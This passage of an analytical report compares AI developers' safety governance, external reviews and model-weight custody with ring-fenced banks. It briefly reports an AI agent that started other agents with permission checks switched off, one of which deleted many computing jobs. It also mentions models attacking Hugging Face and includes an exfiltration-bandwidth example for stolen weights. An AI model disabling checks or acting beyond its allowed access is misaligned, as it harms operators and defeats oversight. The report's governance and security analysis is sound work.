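Staff first run automated tests that they can repeat for every new model. If necessary, they then carry out slower examinations, which may involve outside experts. They report on what the model can do and on the safeguards they plan. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees, reviews these reports. It can recommend release, ask for better evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. It sends its recommendation to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, who makes the final decision.

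The group's position is weak. The chief executive may decide without it, and the framework does not allow the group to "filibuster". Any further action the group recommends should be as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints members for one year at a time, so it can drop an awkward member when the term ends. The 2025 text also no longer includes the requirement, which Caputo described, to consult the board about appointments.

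OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision, and the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. The framework gives an overruled adviser no formal right of appeal to either body, although any employee may report a suspected breach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, refers to the same procedure for release decisions.

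Anthropic gives one person, the responsible scaling officer, a stronger formal role. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the officer then decided together whether to release it. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing it. The officer also oversaw the resources for carrying out the policy, received reports of breaches and notified the board of serious ones. The policy did not protect the officer from dismissal.

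Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven founders, became its responsible scaling officer in October 2024. A founder has much more to lose from a delay than an ordinary risk manager, because of a large shareholding. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, somebody on a fixed salary would be a better choice, but that person would have less standing than a founder in an argument with the chief executive.

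Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to governance and review, and covers a review done before staff start using a model internally. Such a review is valuable because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face.

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under its February 2025 framework, staff had to prepare a response plan when a model reached a warning threshold, and one or more councils of senior staff had to approve the plan. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the council for the most powerful systems. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired another.

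| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Safety staff, sometimes with outside testers | Safety staff, sometimes with outside testers | Safety staff, sometimes with outside testers |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and the responsible scaling officer | The staff who prepare the response plan |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Internal councils |
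| Who else is involved | The board can reverse the decision | The board and the trust hear of it before release | No independent body |
| Who can remove the advisers | The leadership, which also chooses the group each year | Management | Management |

At all three companies, safety advice goes first to executives or their appointees. The studies of bank risk officers offer weak evidence that reporting directly to the board works better.

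### A promise of computing power

Safety researchers need computing power as well as salaries, because many of their experiments involve training or running large models. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years.

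That promise was smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and did not grow with later use. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chip-years by then (a chip-year is one chip running for a year), the team's 20% would be 20,000 chip-years, or 5,000 in each of the four years. If the company's total use later grew to 200,000 chip-years a year, the team would get 2.5% of it, and OpenAI would still be keeping its promise.

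OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune, which published their accounts that month, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that it had never received anything close to 20%. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" on safety and was committed to doing it. OpenAI said it would continue the work across its other research teams.

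The pledge and the dissolution are documented, but the size of the shortfall is not. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI published no figures that would settle it. The pledge also had no timetable, so OpenAI could have argued that most of the computing power would come in later years. A ring-fenced budget would need a set amount for each year and somebody outside the team's management who could check whether the team had received it.

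Former employees also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said the company had never taken back any such shares and that the clause allowing it should not have existed. OpenAI then released former employees from these promises. The episode is a reason not to treat their earlier silence as approval. It also shows how pay in shares can expose safety staff to commercial pressure even after they leave.

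OpenAI has since spent heavily on one kind of safety work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of new monitoring for its Astra model at about 20%. But OpenAI wanted to sell Astra, so the people responsible for revenue had a reason to fund the monitoring. No product depended on the Superalignment team's research. A developer's total spending on safety can therefore rise while research with no immediate commercial use remains vulnerable.

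### Team closures and departures

OpenAI closed another group in October 2024, when Miles Brundage left the company. Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, wrote that neither it nor any other leading developer was ready, but said a main reason he left was that he wanted to publish more freely.

OpenAI's head of preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, also gave up his post in 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, the company said that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework, and that it had moved all governance of preparedness work under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. Candela described the move as a personal choice, so his departure is poor evidence of commercial pressure.

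In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, a small group that explained the company's mission to staff and the public. The company called this a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, its chief futurist. Achiam has since left, as have the ethics lead Chloé Bakalar and the head of safety Johannes Heidecke, according to IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Financial Times.

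The most serious dispute concerns the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and that the company called this streamlining before going public. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and then added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

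Both sides agree that different senior staff now lead the work on different risks, but they disagree about whether those staff still form a team. For a ring-fence, the name matters less than whether somebody can see all of a model's risks and has the authority to act on them. Jain may have both, since the three leaders report to her. But executives made the change on their own authority, when a long investigation or a delayed release could have hurt the share sale. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves.

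OpenAI's May 2026 framework lets the head of preparedness propose changes to it, but that right means little if executives can redefine the post or leave it empty.

Anthropic has lost safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. In an open letter, he wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions, both at Anthropic and elsewhere, but he did not accuse the company of a particular breach.

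These departures do not prove that commercial pressure drove people out, because AI companies reorganise often and experienced researchers have many job offers. Comparing the turnover of safety staff with that of similar product researchers would help, but no developer publishes these figures. The closures are better evidence, because they show that executives can remove or divide a safety team without an outsider's consent. A ring-fenced bank could not merge its risk department into the investment bank's in this way.

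### Anthropic's changed release commitments

Executives can also leave a safety team in place and change the rules it applies. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to have certain safeguards ready, or pause, if a model reached a certain level of capability. In February 2026 it dropped the central promise to pause, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and campaigns for stricter rules.

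Kaplan told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The argument is that if Anthropic stopped, less careful companies would build the same systems and Anthropic would lose its influence over how the industry develops. This could be true, but any competitor could say the same, and the argument becomes stronger as a pause becomes more expensive. A promise that holds only while competitors are also cautious gives little protection against competitive pressure.

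Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a reason that concerns safety staff more directly. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

Suppose a tester must decide from unclear evidence whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a positive finding would stop sales worth $5 billion, everybody around the tester has a reason to question it. If it would only lead to a public report and extra monitoring costing $50 million, the tester can report it more freely. Removing the automatic pause may therefore have led testers to report more honestly, but it also made it easier for executives to accept a worrying finding and carry on. The company could instead have kept the promise to pause and relieved the pressure on testers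 by having an outsider make the measurement.

Gallagher also criticises how Anthropic responded to California's law on frontier AI, which requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. An auditor who checked compliance with the legal document would probably find nothing wrong, because it required so little. Gallagher suggests that companies should not write their own safety standards, just as they do not write the accounting rules for their own audits.

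### Other rules under pressure

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. The company acknowledged in its safety report that the safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) might not appear to meet the standard in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods.

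The wording only weakly supports OpenAI's reading. The description of the cybersecurity risk mentions long-range autonomy, but the list of required safeguards does not. That list requires protection against misalignment before any large-scale internal use of a High model. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, both concluded that the text was clear. The Safety Advisory Group could advise on the question, but the chief executive had the authority to decide it, even though the rule was meant to constrain the company.

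Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves a model's performance. On 12 February 2026, Google released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google pointed to those for Gemini 3 Pro, then added that it had done further tests and found the system safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Google may well have done adequate tests that it did not publish at the time.

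In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model with a rate of lying above 50% on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%, arguing that the rule did not apply to models designed for coding.

OpenAI faced the hardest case under its framework in the summer of 2026, when Astra approached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a model at that level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in that version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. By August the company was rewriting it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release.

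OpenAI benefited from writing the standard late because it knew more about the dangers than it had in 2025. But the people writing the standard also knew which product it would delay. Ring-fencing reduces this problem for banks because Parliament and the regulator write the rules, although banks lobby to change them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers can provide some of the independence that internal teams lack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an external review on 20 October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Anthropic had raised its estimate from "very low" in February.

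The reviewers saw the internal version of the risk report, which included material Anthropic had withheld from the public. They did not have wider access to the company's systems or data, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. The reviewers said its comments had not changed their conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

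This conclusion is more worrying than the agreement on "low" suggests. If limited capability is the main protection, each new model can raise the risk even if the safety team works as well as before. The withheld examples also made the monitoring look worse, so anyone who read only the published report would have been too optimistic.

The same risk report also shows that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations with its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but an internal audit team that routinely checked whether filters were switched on might have found the gap in weeks.

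### Evaluators inside the company

METR's access has since improved. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Six METR staff received such access in October, with company hardware and a place to work, according to 春夏冬's (2026) article for a Japanese news site, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic gave up its veto over the publication of their risk analysis but could still redact confidential information.

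METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it did not want confidential information to help other AI developers. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and describe the kinds of evidence missing. Outsiders therefore know that the evidence exists but mostly have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

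A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dealt with the risk that automated research might produce dangerous systems too quickly. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is the kind of borderline judgement that Karnofsky described. The disagreement does not show that anybody at Anthropic gave in to pressure, since METR was itself uncertain. But readers would not have had a second opinion if only Anthropic had examined the evidence.

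*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence standards that apply to accountants and considers it too small for the task. More importantly, Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. A bank supervisor, by contrast, has a legal right to information and can punish a bank that refuses to provide it.

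Gyges is right that METR has no authority to stop a release, but METR does have some influence. It published criticisms that Anthropic would not have welcomed in the week before the company filed to sell shares. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a hostile report, investors and regulators would notice. This influence is weaker than a legal right, and probably weakest when the commercial stakes are highest.

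OpenAI began a similar programme in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Cooling-off periods are a sensible precaution because the hope of a better job biased stock analysts. The programme could let researchers compare the outside evaluators' findings with those of OpenAI's own safety team.

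### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The accord is voluntary and only two pages long, and its signatories have promised to add more layers of checking. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers.

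The first layer of oversight is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any attempt by the model to enter computer systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems the team finds. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the people running the controls, the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

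The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them, and the table compares them with the three lines model that banks use.

| Layer of the accord | Closest part of the three lines model | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | First line, with some of the second line's monitoring | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
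| Internal team | Third line, internal audit | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | None, because the three lines are all internal | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | The board that receives the audit reports | Companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The largest gap is in the second line, which in a bank can challenge a risk before the business takes it. The accord's internal team checks whether controls work, but nobody in the four layers has the job of opposing a release. A developer could have excellent controls, check them carefully and still release a model that its safety team considered too dangerous.

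The best feature is the route to the board. If the committee hears directly from the staff who run the controls and from the auditors, executives will find it harder to filter bad news. OpenAI already has a committee that could fill this role, while other signatories may have to create one. But the wording on timing is weak. The White House said only that each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by the end of January, in a statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post).

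The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards in place. Early auditors could help improve those standards. They could also end up checking compliance with whatever standards the company later chose to write, which is the problem Gallagher identified in Anthropic's legal framework.

None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, protects the safety team's budget, pay or tenure. Executives could cut the team's computing power, pay its members in shares or replace its leader and still comply. The British rules for ring-fenced banks are stricter about staffing and access to the board, and a regulator enforces them. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

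### Independent ratings of company governance

Several outside organisations grade AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes the best-known ratings in its AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence on each company from public documents and a survey, and a panel of independent experts grades the company in six areas, including governance and accountability.

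In the July 2025 edition, the experts gave Anthropic an A- for governance, OpenAI a C- and Google DeepMind a D. The overall grades were closer together, at C+, C and C- respectively. By December 2025 OpenAI had risen to C+ overall, level with Anthropic, and Google DeepMind to C. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates risk management on a percentage scale, gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20% in July 2025. Both organisations ranked the companies in the same order in July, and neither rated any of them highly overall.

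These ratings mostly measure what companies have written down or chosen to disclose. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reports that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs tested early versions of its o3 model, but does not say whether an unfavourable result would have delayed the release. According to the 2025 index, OpenAI was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders can therefore criticise the policy, but they cannot tell from it how managers treat an employee who uses it.

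Grades can also go out of date quickly. All the grades given here predate Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, OpenAI's reorganisation of its preparedness work and the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic received an A- for governance in July 2025 but withdrew its main release commitment seven months later. An index could become more informative by recording how often executives overruled safety advice, how much of their promised computing power safety teams received, and how long those teams' leaders stayed. Companies would have to supply most of these figures, and an outside auditor would have to check them.

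## Model weights: custody, theft and insolvency

A safety team can hold back a model only while its employer controls who has the weights. The rules for British banks offer limited guidance because weights, unlike deposits, can be copied. If a ring-fenced bank wrongly sends £1 million to its sister company, the money leaves one set of accounts and appears in another, so somebody should notice, and a court can order the sister company to return it. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer goes on serving customers and may never find out.

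Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a developer whose weights leak cannot shut down the systems other people build with them.

A developer has to keep working copies of its weights on many servers at all times, because the servers that answer customers use the weights to produce every word. Without access to them, the commercial business would have to close. A ring-fence therefore has to allow paid use while limiting copying of the weights and changes in how the company uses the model.

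Changing how a model's weights are used can matter as much as stealing them. Anthropic sells its Fable 5 model widely but offers Mythos 5, which has identical weights, only to invited organisations. Fable 5 differs in having broader filters against dangerous requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's own document. An executive who moved a customer from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 would change what that customer could do without copying the weights.

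Competitors can also imitate a model without its weights through distillation, in which they put many questions to the model and train their own on the answers. American security agencies warned in September 2026 that six Chinese firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Know-how is even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that an employee can pass on some techniques in a brief conversation.

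A fence around the weights is still useful despite these gaps, because somebody who steals the weights has the finished model at once, without the filters. A distiller must first send thousands of requests, which the developer can look for, and then train a model.

### Barriers to copying

Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, though it has withheld caveats about six of them from the public. Under these controls, two people must approve access, staff log in with physical security keys, and only approved software may run. The company also divides its network into separate parts and looks for unusual activity.

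Limiting how much data a machine can send out slows the theft of model weights, because the weights are so large. Suppose a model fills two terabytes, and one machine serves 100 customers at once by sending each of them 300 characters a second, or about 30 kilobytes a second in total. If the network allows no more than that, copying the weights from this machine would take more than two years, by which time the model would be obsolete. But a thief who controlled 1,000 such machines, and took a different part of the weights from each, could finish in under 19 hours. The developer therefore also needs to monitor outgoing data across all the machines together.

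Protected hardware keeps the weights encrypted until they reach a sealed part of the chip, which releases them only to software it has checked. This can prevent the machine's owner from reading the weights. It doesn't control which customers use the model, because the approved software will run for anyone the operator gives access to.

Logs let investigators reconstruct what happened, provided the logs cover everybody. At Anthropic, an employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes it was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Such agents are insiders too, and requiring two people to approve access does little if an agent already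 has access.

All these barriers can restrain executives too, but only if executives cannot change the permissions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once models can automate AI research, developers restrict what every insider can do with them, "up to and including the company's CEO". This would be a defence against commercial pressure, but Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry and does not promise to do it if other developers do not.

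### RAND's five security levels

Most of this debate uses the scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company. Each of the scale's five levels describes the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

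| Security level | Attackers that the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | Operations that those states treat as a top priority |

Level 5 is still mostly a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt, from May 2026, to write down the level's requirements, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. At the other extreme, the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, but expected them to confine weights to data centres.

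Anthropic says it designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use newly discovered weaknesses. It adds that no frontier developer could stop those stronger attackers. These limits place the company well below level 4, and it may not fully reach level 3 because of the gap for insiders.

That is Anthropic's opinion of its competitors, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar picture. Some developers have committed to stopping cybercrime groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Research also suggests that AI data centres might not withstand the best-equipped attackers. The report identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, since a theft can go unnoticed and a victim has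 little reason to announce it.

Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. It will not commit to this unless competitors do the same. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, traces this condition to the argument about competitors that the company also used to justify dropping its promise to pause.

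The argument has some force for theft. If three developers have equally capable models and two are easy to steal from, securing the third hardly reduces the chance that a hostile state obtains one. But the argument is weakest for the leading developer, because a thief cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. Anthropic's models are among the strongest, so its security matters more than this reasoning implies.

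The company has nevertheless put substantial resources into security. From April 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. Executives made these decisions voluntarily, at some commercial cost, and could also choose to reverse them.

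Better security for model weights does not prevent misuse of the model. In April 2026, contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use several models without ever accessing the weights. The models included the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### A separate owner for the weights

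A developer could put its weights in a custodian, a separate company that owns them and licenses them to the commercial business for stated uses. The custodian's staff would hold the encryption keys. Machines running approved software would receive a key automatically, so customers would notice no delay, but any new use would need consent. The licence might divide decisions like this:

| Decision | Who would make it | Why |
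|---|---|---|
| Answering customers with the agreed filters in place | The commercial company | It happens every second |
| Removing filters for a customer | The custodian, on safety advice | It changes the danger without any copying |
| Copying the weights to a new data centre | Two of the custodian's staff | Every new location is another target |
| Publishing the weights | The custodian's board | Nobody can reverse it |
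| Pledging the weights to a lender | Nobody | A lender that took them could choose their next user |

The custodian's directors could refuse an order from the parent only if the parent could not replace them. The owner of General Growth Properties did replace its independent managers. The custodian's directors would also need written grounds for refusing, as a ring-fenced bank's directors do, and a vague licence would not provide them.

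The custodian also needs powers it could realistically use. Withdrawing the keys would cut off every customer, and a board whose only sanction is to close the business will hardly ever apply it. Refusing one additional copy or one new use would do much less damage, so a threat to refuse is more believable.

A custodian may need less money than it seems, because the commercial company can go on paying for the enormous computing power needed to serve customers. A custodian with 100 staff costing $500,000 each would need $50 million a year. It should collect this in advance, because a licensee in trouble may stop paying its fees. Storing an encrypted copy of the weights is cheap, so the custodian could afford to preserve a model if its group failed, but it probably couldn't afford to keep the service open.

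New models are a more serious difficulty. A developer makes its own weights and replaces them often, unlike a bank, whose deposits come from outside. If the commercial company trained its next model outside the arrangement, the custodian would soon hold only obsolete weights. The custodian would have to own each model from its first saved version, which means also controlling access to the training machines.

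Owning the weights may give a custodian less legal protection than it seems. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that it is far from clear what rights a company has in its weights, because courts could regard them as purely functional and outside copyright. According to *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a guide by the law firm Baker Donelson, companies commonly rely on trade secret law instead. That law protects only information that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A custodian's position would therefore depend more on its keys and contracts than on its legal title, and would be very weak if the commercial company kept a copy of the weights.

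### Cloud providers and lenders

Most developers run at least some models on other companies' machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical online post, noted that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three rent computers to Anthropic and compete with it. The post is right about the scope of the promise, but it is not evidence that any of the three has tried to steal weights, and each would risk a very valuable business by doing so. Anthropic says its exposure grows as it adds computers from providers whose security varies.

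If the custodian held the keys and the hardware was protected, a provider could host the weights without being able to read them. It could still switch the machines off if nobody paid the bill. The computing contract therefore matters if the group fails, even when the weights are well secured.

If a developer borrows against its weights and defaults, the lender can claim them and will normally want to sell them for the highest price. Baker Donelson advises lenders to check that their claims cover the weights, which may not fit the standard descriptions of collateral. A ban on pledging weights would keep lenders from getting such claims, just as Texas barred Oncor from pledging its assets for the group's debts. The developer would then pay more to borrow, or borrow less.

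### When an AI developer goes bankrupt

Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), another law firm's guide, found virtually no bankruptcy cases about AI assets. The best-known failure, of the software company Builder.ai in 2025, mainly involved alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about its technology. The analysis below is therefore an interpretation of general American law.

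When a developer without a custodian files for bankruptcy, nearly everything it owns, including any rights it has in its weights, enters the estate, which is the property available to creditors. The company or a trustee then decides which contracts to keep, but may have no right to transfer the data and software licences that a buyer would need. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, writing about AI products in February 2026, expects ownership structure to determine such outcomes, because a bankrupt company often controls only its own modifications to somebody else's model.

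The court can then approve a sale free of earlier claims. Creditors will want a quick sale. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that leading models lose their value within months, as newer ones appear. If weights worth $1 billion on the day of filing lost half their value every six months, a sale nine months later would bring in about $350 million. Each month spent checking whether a buyer can be trusted would cost creditors tens of millions of dollars.

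Security may also deteriorate before the sale. Baker Donelson notes that companies in distress have often cut security spending and staff. Such cuts make theft easier and weaken the claim that the weights are a trade secret. Older models with little resale value are at particular risk, because a court may let the estate abandon them. In July 2025 a court let the bankrupt cryptocurrency lender BlockFi abandon its stored data, over a creditor's objection, to avoid storage costs and cybersecurity risks (ABI, *BlockFi Inc., In re*, 2025). Securely deleting a dangerous old model would be a good outcome, but an estate with no money might not do it carefully.

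### Safety promises under a new owner

American bankruptcy law protects customers' privacy better than it protects a developer's safety policy. A bankrupt company cannot sell personal data in breach of the privacy policy it had when it filed, unless the court appoints an ombudsman, holds a hearing and finds no sign that the sale would break other laws. When the genetic testing company 23andMe failed in 2025, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened. The court eventually approved a sale to a nonprofit linked to the company's founder and held that state privacy laws still applied to the sale.

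Bankruptcy law has no equivalent rule for a promise to test a model before release or to keep its filters on. Such promises are mostly statements of a developer's intentions. A company that bought only the weights would have no duty to adopt the promises, and one that bought the whole business could rewrite them immediately. Legal requirements would be more likely to survive a sale. California's law on frontier AI, for example, would also bind a large enough buyer, though the buyer could comply with a document as thin as Anthropic's.

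In the 23andMe case, the court looked at the formal policy in force when the company filed for bankruptcy and disregarded the statements it had accumulated on its website. This suggests that legislators could give a written safety policy the same standing as that formal policy and require an expert to report on any proposed buyer. Until they do, a developer that wants its safeguards to survive insolvency has to build them into contracts or into the ownership of the weights.

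### What a bankruptcy-remote custodian could secure

If a bankruptcy-remote entity owned the weights, the developer's estate would contain only a licence to use them. Courts have often held that a bankrupt company cannot transfer a non-exclusive intellectual property licence without the licensor's consent. In several federal circuits, including the one that covers Delaware, the company may not keep such a licence for its own use unless the licensor agrees. The entity could therefore refuse a careless buyer, or consent only if the buyer kept the developer's safeguards.

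This is a promising use of existing law, but nobody has tested it on weights. Baker Donelson describes the rule as applying to patent and copyright licences, and a court might not extend it to trade secrets. Creditors could also argue that the transfer to the custodian was a disguised loan, or that the two companies had never been separate. Their case would be easy to make if the custodian shared its parent's directors, staff and bank account.

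The rules work differently if the custodian fails. A licensee of intellectual property can usually keep using it if it keeps paying, even if the bankrupt owner wants to end the licence. That protects the commercial company and its customers, but could leave them using the model with nobody supervising how they use it. An agreement to pass the keys to a second custodian would help. Baker Donelson reports growing interest in a related device, escrow, in which a third party stores the weights and gives them to a customer if the supplier becomes insolvent. Ordinary escrow keeps the service going, but it would create another copy of the weights, with no safety conditions unless the contract imposed some.

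The most serious objection to putting weights in a custodian's hands is that it could unfairly reduce compensation for people harmed by a model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argued that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt most AI start-ups, because their assets were largely intangible, and that victims would recover only part of their losses. The largest developers now have much more money, but the reasoning still applies to others. If a developer owes victims $20 billion and has $5 billion in cash and weights worth $10 billion, the victims could receive up to $15 billion. If a custodian keeps the weights out of their reach, they could receive only $5 billion.

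A developer could avoid most of this conflict by letting the custodian approve or reject buyers for the model, while the sale proceeds go to creditors and victims. If the approval requirement reduced the price from $10 billion to $8 billion, creditors and victims would lose $2 billion, instead of the $10 billion they would lose if the model were fully shielded from their claims.

Schneier on Security proposes that the United States nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail financially and turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. Unlike a custodian, the government could pay for computing and staff. But it would need the money and legal authority very soon after the failure, and it would have its own reasons to change how the models were used.

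### The withdrawal order of June 2026

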